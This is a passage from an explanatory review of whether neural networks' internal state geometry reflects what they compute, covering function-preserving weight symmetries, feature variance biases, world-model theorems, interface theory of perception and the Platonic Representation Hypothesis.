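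At the level of *use*, a state is a representation only if it affects later processing or behaviour. Interventions provide the best evidence of such an effect. Electrical stimulation of a face-selective brain region makes people see face-like forms, and damage to the region impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. For a language model, researchers would have to show that changing the state changes the output in a predictable way. They can also distinguish errors in the state itself from errors in how the system uses it. When someone wearing prism glasses misses a target, the error arises from how the system uses intact information to guide the hand.

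Evidence that a system uses an internal state is hard to get in brains, where precise interventions are difficult. Such evidence also doesn't establish what the state is about, as shown by the long dispute over what the frog's visual states represent.

The scrambled temperature code shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a lookup table connects the code to a furnace, which runs at 10° and 20° and stays off at 30° and 40°.

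| Question about the code | Answer |
|---|---|
| What information does it carry? | Which of the four temperatures it is |
| What can a linear probe read from it? | Almost nothing |
| What can a lookup table read from it? | Which of the four temperatures it is |
| What does the furnace use? | Whether it is at most 20° or at least 30° |

If someone forces the code from 7 to 1, changing its reading from 10° to 20°, the furnace therefore keeps running.

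### Reading states to predict behaviour

Predicting a network's behaviour from its states requires knowing when a state will occur and what it will lead to. A content label often covers only one of these. In the classifier whose training photographs showed grass if and only if they showed a dog, "dog" and "grass" describe the unit equally well during training. Given a photograph of an empty lawn, a researcher who labels the unit "dog" will wrongly expect it to stay inactive. One who labels it "grass" will correctly expect it to be active, but can't tell from the label that the network will then answer "dog". Egan's theory proper would include both facts, because it specifies what the network computes from input to output. So even if she is right that the choice of gloss depends on the researcher's aims, some glosses are much worse than others for prediction.

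For familiar kinds of input, a correlation between a network's state and its answer may be enough to predict the answer. A state can predict an answer without helping to produce it, as a falling barometer predicts rain without causing it. But the prediction can fail on new inputs where the state and the answer no longer correlate. Editing such a state would also leave the answer unchanged, so anyone who wants to change a network's behaviour by editing its states needs evidence that the network uses them. That evidence also gives some reason to trust the prediction on unfamiliar inputs, but doesn't guarantee it, because the network may use the same state differently there.

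## Whether what a network computes fixes the geometry of its states

Networks can compute the same function with many different arrangements of states, even when they have only two inputs. This makes it harder to predict a network's behaviour from its states.

### One function, many arrangements

Suppose a network receives two independent numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which vary equally, and has to output $x_1$. The network is linear. It multiplies the inputs by one set of weights to get its hidden layer (the layer between input and output), then multiplies the hidden layer by a second set, the readout, with no nonlinear function in between. Here are two such networks:

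| Network | Hidden layer | Readout | Output | Share of hidden variance due to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $(x_1,\ 10x_2)$ | $(1,\ 0)$ | $x_1$ | 99% |
| B | $(10x_1,\ x_2)$ | $(0.1,\ 0)$ | $x_1$ | 1% |

Multiplying a variable by 10 multiplies its variance by 100, so $x_2$ accounts for 100/101 of the variance in A's hidden layer. Someone who looked only at those states would think that A mainly used $x_2$, which has no effect on its output.

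The distances between states differ just as much. In A, the states for the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1) are 10 apart, and those for (0, 0) and (1, 0) are 1 apart. In B, these distances are 1 and 10. Across all six pairs of the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the correlation between A's distances and B's is −0.49.

The same trick works in any linear network. Call the input weights $W_1$ and the readout $W_2$, and take any invertible matrix $Q$. Replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ changes every hidden state, but the output stays the same because

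$$W_2Q^{-1}QW_1x = W_2W_1x$$

To get from A to B, $Q$ multiplies the first hidden unit by 10 and divides the second by 10. If $Q$ only rotates or reflects the hidden states, all distances between them stay the same. Any other $Q$ can stretch some directions and shrink others.

Since $Q$ is invertible, it destroys no information. A linear probe fitted to B will recover $x_1$ as accurately as one fitted to A. But a probe fitted to A and then applied to B will output $10x_1$.

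### When economy fixes the geometry

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every set of weights with which a two-layer linear network can reach the lowest possible training error. The matrix $Q$ describes only part of the freedom in choosing these weights. A network can also do almost anything with aspects of the input that the task doesn't need, provided that the readout ignores them or cancels them out. They identified four types of solution by what else the weights minimise. "Size" here means a sum of squares.

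| Type of solution | What it keeps as small as possible | Do the training data fix the similarity matrix? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing further | No |
| Least-squares | The size of the overall map from input to output | No |
| Minimum representation-norm | The size of the hidden activity plus that of the readout | Yes |
| Minimum weight-norm | The size of all the weights | Yes |

They showed how much freedom the first type allows with a task in which a network links items to positions in a hierarchy. They found weights that solve the task perfectly while the hidden states, when plotted, form the shape of an elephant. The similarity matrix of these states has plenty of structure, but none of it comes from the hierarchy. In the minimum representation-norm solution, items that are closer in the hierarchy have more similar states. The minimum weight-norm solution gives a mixture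 of the hierarchy and the similarities among the inputs.

In the two-input example, the squared weights add up to 102 in A and about 101 in B. The minimum is 2, which is the total for a network with the hidden layer $(x_1, 0)$ and the readout $(1, 0)$, and also for one with the hidden layer $(0.6x_1, 0.8x_1)$ and the readout $(0.6, 0.8)$. These two networks differ only by a rotation, so the distances between hidden states are the same in both, and neither hidden layer depends on $x_2$.

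Braun and colleagues tested three possible reasons for a network to be economical. The first is robustness to noise in the input. This noise passes through the whole network, so the error it causes depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, which is the same for A and B. The second is low error on new data, which also depends only on the outputs. Neither is a reason for a network to have one hidden layer rather than another that gives the same function.

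Noise in the weights has a different effect, because a disturbance to a readout weight is multiplied by the activity of the hidden unit it reads. On average, such a disturbance does 101 times as much damage in A or B as in the network with the hidden layer $(x_1, 0)$. A disturbance to an input weight is multiplied by the readout. The network therefore does best when its hidden activity and readout are both small. Braun and colleagues prove that, with suitably scaled noise, only minimum representation-norm solutions minimise the expected error, so robustness to weight noise forces the hidden geometry to follow the task.

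This matters for brains, whose synapses are noisy. Artificial networks usually run with nearly exact weights, but training can favour economical solutions in other ways, such as through penalties on large weights. When the researchers trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, starting from small random weights, its states formed a task-specific pattern. That pattern resulted from how training went, since the digits could also be classified with a very different one. The researchers then rearranged the hidden activity for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image. This is easier than preserving the function, because the network's confidence and its answers to new images may change. But even with changes that preserve the function exactly, they could produce a similarity matrix unrelated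 to the task.

They also simulated networks whose weights drift at random while their outputs on the training data stay fixed. A linear decoder fitted at the start soon stopped working. How well one network's states predicted another's depended mainly on which type of solution each network had, and much less on whether they computed the same function. Neuroscientists often treat such predictions as evidence that two systems process information similarly.

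### Nonlinear networks

Most networks apply a nonlinear function to each hidden unit, and then an arbitrary $Q$ no longer works, because mixing the units before the nonlinear step changes the result. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, show that a lot of freedom remains even so. They study networks with one hidden layer and ask which changes to the weights leave the output the same for every possible input. All the changes they consider affect the hidden states through three operations and their inverses:

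- *Addition* puts in new units that have no net effect on the output, such as a unit with a readout weight of zero.
- *Duplication* copies a unit and divides its readout weight among the copies.
- *Scaling* multiplies a unit's activity by some factor and divides its readout weight by the same factor. With ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero, any positive factor works.

Suppose the similarity matrix contains the inner product of each pair of states, so a larger entry means a more similar pair. If $v_j$ lists the activity of unit $j$ across all the inputs, the matrix is a sum with one term per unit:

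$$M = \sum_j v_j v_j^\top$$

Scaling a unit by 10 multiplies its term by 100. Adding a unit adds another term, even if the rest of the network never uses its output.

The researchers illustrate this with XOR, a classic problem in which a network has to say whether two inputs, each +1 or −1, have different signs. They trained 1,000 ReLU networks with two hidden units each. Of these, 296 reached the target error, and the solutions fell into six main types that formed two families. Apart from a constant factor, one member of each family computes

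$$f = \max(0, x_2 - x_1) + \max(0, x_1 - x_2) - 1$$

$$g = 1 - \max(0, x_1 + x_2) - \max(0, -x_1 - x_2)$$

Both give +1 when the signs differ and −1 when they match. But the functions differ at (0, 0), where the first gives −1 and the second gives +1. Theiss and colleagues report that similarity matrices from opposite families are nearly uncorrelated, and someone could attribute this to the difference in function.

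The geometry can also change while the function stays the same on every input. Suppose the network for $f$ gains a third unit with activity $10\max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ and a readout weight of zero, which leaves every output unchanged. The inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) used to produce the same hidden state, but now their states are 20 apart. The state for (1, 1) is far from those for the other three inputs, which remain within 3 of each other. The new unit is a scaled copy of one from the network for $g$. Theiss and colleagues used a similar construction to bring the similarity matrix of a network from one family close to that of a network from the other family, without changing any of the first network's outputs.

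For ReLU networks, the researchers prove that adding hidden units widens the range of correlations a single function allows with a fixed reference matrix, such as one from brain recordings, up to a limit that is the same for every function. If the inputs have enough dimensions compared with the number of test inputs, the range extends as close as you like to both 1 and −1. For images of 784 pixels, this is typically the case with up to 785 test images. With ten such images, 44 hidden units beyond the minimum are enough. Two networks could therefore compute exactly the same function even if one had a correlation of almost 1 with the brain recordings and the other almost −1.

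Minimising the sum of squared weights and biases again removes most of the freedom. Among networks that the three operations connect, the one with the smallest sum has no idle units contributing to its similarity matrix, and each remaining feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. The matrix is unique if the network can reproduce the function without units that work against each other and the contributions of its features are linearly independent. All six XOR types meet both conditions. Minimising hidden activity instead of input weights can fail to give an answer. If a unit is inactive on every test input, its input weights can grow without limit while its readout weight shrinks towards zero, so the quantity being minimised can always be reduced slightly further.

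These results cover networks with a single hidden layer, and Theiss and colleagues don't claim that their operations generate every network that computes a given function. In deep networks, the geometry of the states could vary more, because later layers can compensate for changes in earlier ones.

### What training produces

The theorems describe what a network could do, but leave open whether training ever leads to states that misrepresent the computation so badly. Also, in A, the network didn't use the variable that dominated its hidden layer. The variance might reflect importance if the network had to use everything it encoded.

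Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested networks that had to use two features equally. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. One output had to match the value of a single entry (the easy feature), and another had to indicate whether the sum of four other entries was odd (the hard feature). The remaining entries were noise. The networks learned both features perfectly, including on inputs they had never seen. The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained.

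*Representation biases*, the follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one about 5 per cent. The readout can compensate by giving the weak signal a larger weight and the strong signal a smaller one, just as network B can use a readout weight of 0.1.

Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. The network learns the easy feature almost immediately, and that feature's share of the variance keeps growing long afterwards, especially while performance on the hard feature is improving fastest. Training on the hard feature first narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The rest of the gap arises because a network can compute the hard feature through different intermediate steps, and the variance from those steps isn't counted as variance due to the answer. When Lampinen and colleagues counted the variance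 due to all 16 combinations of the four relevant entries, and also trained on the hard feature first, the gap vanished.

The direction of the bias varies. Features that were rare in the training data took up less variance than common ones of equal difficulty. In transformers that output several features in sequence, earlier features generally took up more variance. Image classifiers without shortcut connections between layers favoured colour, the easiest feature to learn. Those with such connections favoured shape, the hardest, although a different version of the task reversed that bias. Even the simple networks slightly favoured the hard feature when trained with one common algorithm and moderate dropout (randomly silencing units during training).

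To test whether the network uses its weak signal for the hard feature, the researchers took the difference between the average state with a feature and the average state without it, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. This flipped the network's answer about the chosen feature and, unless the change was extremely large, didn't affect its answer about the other. Flipping the answer about the hard feature took a much smaller change than flipping the answer about the easy one, as one would expect if the hard feature's two values lie closer together.

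A researcher who didn't know what the network computed could easily miss the hard feature. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which states vary most, separates the states into two clusters by the easy feature and shows no visible effect of the hard one. Comparing networks by how similar their states are also misleads. A network trained on both features looks very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Networks trained on several hard features can look more like a network trained on easy features from the same inputs than like each other, even though the easy-feature network can't do their tasks.

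Lampinen and colleagues concede that "bias" may be the wrong word for the states themselves, because the differences in variance reflect real differences in how the network computes the features. The geometry can indicate which features the network learned early and how many ways there were to compute them, but it is a poor guide to which features matter for the output. Ignoring variance wouldn't help, since a network with two outputs can use at most two directions in its last hidden layer, and the rest don't affect its behaviour.

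### Computing with encrypted states

A linear probe would still find the hard feature if someone thought to look for it. Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption as an extreme case, in which even this is impossible. This kind of encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

A toy version uses remainders after dividing by 33. A number is encrypted by cubing it and taking the remainder, so 2 becomes 8, and 4 becomes 31, because 64 = 33 + 31. Multiplying the encrypted numbers gives 248, which leaves a remainder of 17. This is also the encrypted form of 8, because 512 = 15 × 33 + 17. The computer has multiplied 2 by 4, although its inputs were 8 and 31 and its output was 17. Someone with the key can recover the answer, 8, by raising 17 to the seventh power and taking the remainder.

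This toy is easy to crack and can only multiply. Full schemes, the first of which Craig Gentry published in 2009, allow any combination of additions and multiplications, and their designers intend the encrypted states to reveal nothing to anyone without the key. Neither a linear probe nor a similarity matrix would detect anything in them, even though every step of the computation is systematic and correct.

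These states still share some structure with what they stand for. Multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of the product of the originals, which is why the scheme is called homomorphic. The scheme meets Egan's condition for computing a function, which requires transitions among states to match a mathematical operation, even though the distances between encrypted numbers don't match those between the originals. So the example refutes the idea that a computing system must have states whose distances match those of its subject matter, but not the idea that some relation among the states has to match.

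Real networks are unlikely to compute on encrypted states. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical purposes, and Lampinen and colleagues think this may hint at why learning systems tend towards simpler formats. A network would also need to decrypt its results somewhere before the output to act on them.

### The reply from usable information

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove that if two networks have similar representations, in a precise sense, they are also functionally similar on every task that depends only on the input. This seems to contradict all of the above.

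They begin with a set of permitted predictors, such as all linear ones. The usable information that a state $Z$ provides about a target $Y$ is the amount by which seeing $Z$ reduces the error of the best permitted predictor:

$$U = L_0 - L_Z$$

Here $U$ is the usable information, $L_0$ is the lowest average error (measured as cross-entropy) that a permitted predictor can reach without seeing the state, and $L_Z$ is the lowest one can reach after seeing it. A lookup table can get a lot of usable information from the scrambled temperature code, but a linear predictor can get almost none. Two sets of states are representationally similar if permitted maps can reconstruct each from the other. They are functionally similar for a task if they provide the same usable information for it.

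Under these definitions, if a permitted map turns the states of one network into those of another, then anything that can be read from the second can also be read from the first, by applying the map and then the reader. This works only if the set of permitted maps includes such combinations. The reverse doesn't hold, because two networks can keep the same information about a task but discard different information about everything else.

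Almudévar and Ortega compared representational and functional similarity across 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained image classifiers. They measured functional similarity by *stitching*, in which a small trained map feeds the states of one network into the later layers of another. As representational similarity approached its maximum, the proportion of pairs with high functional similarity approached 100 per cent. But many pairs with low representational similarity also had high functional similarity.

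The second finding agrees with Braun and colleagues. The first seems to conflict with their claim that networks with the same representation can compute different functions, but the two papers use "function" in different senses. If the readout of network A, whose hidden layer is $(x_1, 10x_2)$, changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 0.1)$, its states stay the same but its output changes from $x_1$ to $x_2$. Braun and colleagues count this as a change of function, because they go by the output of the network's own readout. Almudévar and Ortega do not, because anyone could fit a new readout to either network and get $x_1$ or $x_2$. The results are compatible because the guarantee covers only what someone could extract from the states, not what the network does with them.

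The measured similarity of two networks also depends on which maps are allowed between their states. If any linear map is allowed, the states of A and B can be reconstructed perfectly from each other, and the score is 1. If only rotations and uniform scaling are allowed, the best map accounts for about 4 per cent of the variance. Almudévar and Ortega found that scores from similarity matrices closely track this stricter measure, so a low score may mean only that some linear map has stretched the states.

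A score just below 1 can also mislead. A network whose hidden layer is $(0, 10x_2)$ can reconstruct 99 per cent of the variance in A's hidden layer, and A can reconstruct all of the variance in that network's hidden layer, so the two score 0.99 on the symmetric measure. But the network has completely lost $x_1$, which is all that A outputs. The theorem covers only perfect reconstruction, and the results on easy and hard features suggest that the missing few per cent can easily contain something important.

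### Large trained models

Almudévar and Ortega didn't test transformers, and Theiss and colleagues studied a single hidden layer, so none of these results directly shows how much the geometry of a large language model's states can vary without changing what the model computes. The architecture partly determines this, and the amount differs from one part of the model to another.

The geometry of the residual stream, the vector that each layer adds to, seems unable to change much without changing what the model computes. Many models rescale this vector by its overall size before each layer reads it. Rotation doesn't change that size, so, as *ARO* (2026) explains, one can rotate the whole stream and preserve the model's function by adjusting every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) allows only a narrower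 set of changes, which reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. Both kinds of change preserve all the distances between states.

Inside an attention head, by contrast, $Q$ can again be any invertible matrix. A head multiplies the vectors by one matrix to get its *values*, averages these over positions in the text, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. No nonlinear function acts on the values in between, so the first matrix can be multiplied by $Q$ and the second by its inverse without changing the output, as the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) sets out. Two models with exactly the same behaviour could therefore have quite different similarity matrices for a head's values. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes how individual units in the MLP blocks of Llama-style models can also be rescaled without changing the function.

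Another question is whether two separately trained models with the same behaviour must have the same geometry. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) starts from a known theorem about the last layer. If two language models assign exactly the same probabilities to the next token in every context, and their vectors don't all lie in a smaller subspace, then their final states are the same up to an invertible linear map. So even identical behaviour does not determine $Q$.

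When two models behave nearly but not exactly alike, their states can differ much more. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models whose predictions are as close as you like, by the standard measure of difference between probability distributions, yet no linear map connects their final states. Both models in a pair put almost all the probability on the same answer, but they divide the tiny remainder differently, depending on which answers have neighbouring states. The researchers found similar mismatches between image classifiers that performed about equally well. In their tests on artificial data, however, wider networks had more similar states. Language models are usually less sure of the next word than a good classifier is of its label, so their predictions may constrain their states more tightly.

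Several experiments would help settle how much freedom trained models use. The easiest is to apply the function-preserving changes to an open model and repeat published analyses of its attention heads and MLP units. Any conclusion that changes as a result can't be about what the model computes. Another is to compare the sum of squared weights in a trained head's two matrices with the smallest sum that gives the same product. This minimum is twice the sum of the product's singular values, the factors by which it stretches different directions. If trained heads come close to it, training has removed most of the freedom in the values, and the distances between them would be more trustworthy.

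The most informative experiment, and the most expensive, would be to train several large models from different random starting points until their predictions nearly matched, then find the simplest kind of map that connects their states at each layer. If rotations were enough, behaviour and training together would fix the distances between states. If it took an arbitrary linear map, they would fix what a refitted linear probe can read, but similarity matrices would still differ. Separately trained networks often end up with similar states, but the networks trained on easy and hard features show that this similarity may come mostly from the features that are easiest to learn. The comparison would therefore have to include the low-variance directions, and interventions would be needed to find out which of them affect the output.

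## Whether success forces internal structure to match the world

A network can perform one fixed task with very different arrangements of internal states, unless noise in the weights or a penalty on large weights favours an economical one. A system that has to succeed in a complicated, changing world might have fewer workable arrangements. Several researchers have argued that such a system must contain something like a model of its surroundings, while others have argued from evolution that it will usually do better without one.

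### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, studied anything that keeps outcomes steady despite disturbances, from an airport control tower to a cow's control of its blood temperature. Let $S$ be the events in the system, $R$ what the regulator does, and $Z$ the outcomes that the two jointly determine. Regulation is optimal when the entropy of the outcomes,

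$$H(Z) = -\sum_k p(z_k)\log p(z_k)$$

is as low as possible, which means that the outcomes vary as little as they can.

Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same event in the same way, so a function $h: S \to R$ describes its behaviour. If a regulator responds to the same event with different actions that lead to different outcomes, it isn't optimal, because shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would make the distribution more uneven and lower its entropy. All of an optimal regulator's responses to an event must therefore lead to the same outcome. Dropping all but one of them doesn't change the outcomes, so the simplest optimal regulator has only one response to each event.

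This result is much weaker than the title suggests. Suppose a cellar stays at 12° in all weather as long as its door is shut. A regulator that always keeps the door shut is optimal, and $h$ assigns "shut" to every kind of weather, so by the theorem's standard the regulator is a model of the weather. The objection that a constant response would qualify is standard, and Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make it in *General agents contain world models*. The theorem also doesn't require $h$ to preserve any relation among events, such as their order. And low entropy isn't the same as success, since a heater that keeps a room at a steady 45° also produces a low-entropy outcome.

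### A world model recovered from behaviour

Richens and colleagues wanted a theorem that a constant response couldn't satisfy. They assume a world with finitely many states, in which an agent can get from any state to any other and has at least two actions. The agent always sees the current state, and the probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another never changes. Someone gives the agent goals, each a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. The theorem states that anyone who knows the agent's policy, meaning which action it takes for each history and goal, can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability, with

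$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If $P$ is 0.5 and the agent is perfect ($\delta = 0$), the estimate is within 0.1 of the truth for $n = 51$ and within 0.01 for $n = 5{,}001$.

The proof relies on either-or goals. Suppose a lever opens a door 30 per cent of the time. We tell the agent to pull it ten times and let it choose between the goals "the door opens at most $k$ times" and "the door opens more than $k$ times". A perfect agent picks whichever is more likely. For $k = 2$ it picks "more than 2" (probability 0.62), and for $k = 3$ it picks "at most 3" (probability 0.65). From where its choice switches, we can infer that the door opens about three times in ten.

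Richens and colleagues also proved that the theorem does not hold for agents that only pursue goals they can reach in one step. Such an agent can be optimal even if its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. They also ran experiments in a random world with 20 states and five actions, where the agents violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. The average error of the recovered model still shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their world or act partly at random. The extended theorem requires success on a narrower range of goals.

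However, the method extracts the world model from the agent's policy, not its activations. Richens and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the method works even when a company keeps an agent's weights private. But it means the theorem doesn't establish that internal states structurally resemble the world. Two agents can have the same policy but very different hidden states, and the method would recover the same world model from both. The theorem would also apply to an agent that computed on encrypted states. The theorem proves that a capable agent must have information about how its world works, but that information could be in any format. Richens and colleagues add that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan.

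### Too many possible inputs

Poldrack argues that successful systems need structured states because there are too many possible inputs to learn one by one. His example is a greyscale photograph of his cat, which has about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible brightness levels. One pixel allows 256 images and two allow 65,536. The number of possible images of the photograph's size has more than 3.7 million digits, so no lookup table could have an entry for each. Even a fruit fly, with about 5,600 photoreceptors, faces this problem, which is known as the "curse of dimensionality".

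A system can succeed only by treating many inputs alike. This requires assumptions about which differences matter, and those assumptions help only if they fit the world. Convolutional layers, for instance, apply the same weights to every small patch of an image. This suits a world in which neighbouring points tend to belong together and an image of a cat still shows a cat if the cat is moved three pixels down. Poldrack concludes that any system that behaves intelligently must have internal states with causal, informational and structural relations to the world.

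The argument explains why a scrambled code and a lookup table can handle four temperatures but not photographs. But only the system's responses to new inputs have to fit the world, and those responses don't determine the distances between its internal states. The fit can also be in the weights, as in a convolutional layer. So Poldrack gives a good reason to think a successful system depends on the structure of the world, but a weaker reason to expect that structure in a similarity matrix.

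His argument is more persuasive for systems that have to keep learning. If inputs that call for similar responses already produce similar internal states, a simple readout can learn a new task from a few examples. Without that similarity, it would have to learn each case separately.

### Perception tuned to payoff

In *The interface theory of perception*, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash deny that natural selection favours perception that preserves the world's structure. They compare perception to a computer desktop, where a text file's icon is useful although the file itself has no colour or shape. They write, "An interface serves to guide useful actions, not to resemble truth." One of their examples is the male jewel beetle, which looks for females' glossy, dimpled, brown wing casings. When people threw away beer bottles with the same qualities, the males swarmed the bottles and ignored the females.

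Suppose an animal lays its eggs in pools, and the eggs do best in 50 units of water. The payoff falls off evenly above and below that amount. The animal finds pools of 20, 40, 60 and 80 units, but has only two internal states to tell them apart.

| Water in the pool | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Order-keeping code | low | low | high | high |
| Payoff-tuned code | poor | good | good | poor |

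The animal finds two different pools at random and uses its internal state to choose one. The order-keeping code doesn't help, because "low" and "high" pools both yield an average payoff of 30. With the payoff-tuned code, the animal gets 40 unless the pools hold 20 and 80 units, so it averages 36.7. Both codes carry one bit of information about the water. But the payoff-tuned code assigns one state to 20 and 80 and another to the amounts between them, so no ordering of its states matches the order of the amounts.

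Hoffman and colleagues ran simulations in which agents with different codes foraged for resources, and agents that collected higher payoffs had more offspring. Agents with codes tuned to payoff routinely drove out agents with codes tuned to the world's structure. Those tuned to structure survived only if the payoff rose or fell steadily with the amount of the resource.

Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth* describes two mathematical results that support the same conclusion. The first, the Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem, states that in an evolutionary game with one task, codes tuned to payoffs generally beat faithful ones. The second is that a payoff function is very unlikely to preserve the order of the amounts of a resource when there are many of them. If every ranking of the payoffs were equally likely, 2 of the 24 rankings of four amounts would follow the order of the amounts, upwards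 or downwards. With ten amounts, only 2 of about 3.6 million would. Real payoffs aren't this random, since 49 units of water are usually about as good as 50.

The Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* objects that the simulations confuse perception with behaviour, because they treat what an organism sees as equivalent to what it does. The pools illustrate the problem, since an animal with a separate state for each amount could work out the payoffs afterwards and would also average 36.7. The payoff-tuned code beats the order-keeping one only because the animal has so few states. The commentary also points out that an interface is itself a mapping of the world, and "poor" and "good" mirror the order of the payoffs.

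### Many goals and one code

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues reply in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022) that animals have many goals and don't see the world differently for each one. Suppose our animal also drinks from the pools, and the payoff for drinking is the amount of water.

| Code | Average payoff, laying eggs | Average payoff, drinking |
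|---|---|---|
| Order-keeping, two states | 30 | 63.3 |
| Payoff-tuned, two states | 36.7 | 50 |
| A separate state for each amount | 36.7 | 66.7 |

The code that was best for laying eggs is now useless for drinking. Dalla Riva cites Anderson's related point that an animal often needs to know in which direction things have gone wrong. If 20 and 80 units of water produce the same state, the animal can tell that the amount is bad but not whether it needs more or less.

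Berke and colleagues tested this with simulated agents whose codes represented 11 amounts of a resource with two internal states, red and green. In each generation, 1,000 agents made 100 choices, and an agent's number of offspring depended on its total payoff. An agent always knew the current payoff function but couldn't change its code to suit that function. After 1,500 generations, an order-preserving code was the most common one in 8 per cent of simulations with a single payoff function, 12 per cent with five, more than half with 200, and 97 per cent with 2,000.

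But with only two states, keeping the order just means dividing the range at a single point. With 2,000 payoff functions, 82 per cent of the surviving agents divided it as evenly as possible, with five amounts on one side and six on the other. The payoff functions were smooth curves, so neighbouring amounts usually had similar payoffs. An agent that had to give several amounts the same state therefore lost the least payoff by grouping neighbours.

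Dalla Riva proves a more general result. For any two amounts $w$ and $w'$, take the squared difference in payoff and average it over all the goals $f$:

$$\sigma^2(w,w') = \mathbb{E}_f\left[(f(w)-f(w'))^2\right]$$

If this is zero, the two amounts can share a state without adding error. If it is positive, the best code gives them different states, provided there are enough states. When there aren't, the best code merges amounts in the way that minimizes the average squared error in estimating payoffs. If our animal lays eggs and drinks equally often, this error is 100 for the order-keeping code, the lowest possible with two states, and 250 for the payoff-tuned code.

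But the error doesn't depend on which state stands for which amount. If the animal has four states, it can assign them to the four amounts in any of 24 ways and do equally well, so the scrambled temperature code would be as good as the mercury column. Having many goals forces a code to keep distinctions, but it favours keeping neighbouring amounts together only when states are scarce and neighbours have similar payoffs, or when the machinery that reads the states is simple.

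The reply also depends on the code staying the same when the goal changes. Berke and colleagues defend this for human vision by noting that visual illusions persist after we learn they are illusions, but they admit the issue is controversial. The assumption fits an image classifier whose early layers serve many tasks. It fits language models less well, because instructions at the start of a prompt can change the model's states for all the text that follows.

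### Whether networks converge on one structure

If success pushes internal states towards the structure of the world, successful networks should come to resemble one another. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compare this model to Plato's ideal reality behind appearances.

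To measure agreement between two networks, they find the $k$ inputs whose states are closest to that of input $i$ in each network. If $A_i$ and $B_i$ are these two sets of neighbours, the score for $n$ inputs is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|A_i\cap B_i|}{k}$$

For instance, if a dog photograph's two nearest neighbours are a puppy and a wolf in one network and a puppy and a cat in the other, its overlap is one half.

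Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had internal states more similar to one another's. They also compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more its nearest neighbours for the captions matched a vision model's nearest neighbours for the images. The highest score, measured as the average fraction of neighbours shared, was only 0.16, and the researchers leave open whether this is strong agreement. It is far above chance, since with ten neighbours and 1,024 image–caption pairs, unrelated states would score about 0.01 on average.

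To explain the trend, they suggest that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, that larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and that training favours simple solutions. They also prove that convergence occurs in an idealised world. Some models learn to tell whether two observations happened close together. In the ideal solution, the similarity of the states for $a$ and $b$ equals, up to a constant,

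$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}$$

If 10 per cent of scenes contain a dog, 5 per cent a lead and 4 per cent both, dogs and leads appear together 0.04/0.005 = 8 times as often as they would if they were independent, so they get similar states. If photographs and sentences both record events without losing anything, these probabilities are the same for both, and so are the similarities between states.

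Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real captions lose a great deal of information, and they found that more detailed captions increased the agreement. Even in the idealised world, the states would match only one kind of structure, which is how often things occur together, so the state for a dog could be closer to the state for a lead than to the state for a wolf.

### What the follow-up work found

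Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that a network's size distorts some measures of agreement. Measures that compare whole similarity matrices, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), give unrelated states a positive score, which grows with the number of dimensions in the activation vectors relative to the number of inputs. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the best score expected by chance.

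To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one network's inputs so that they no longer corresponded to the other's, recalculated the score many times, and took the level $\tau$ that shuffled scores exceed only 5 per cent of the time. The corrected score is

$$\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

where $s$ is the original score. If $s$ is 0.6 and $\tau$ is 0.5, the corrected score is 0.2. When they reported a best match across layers, they also recalculated the best match after each shuffle.

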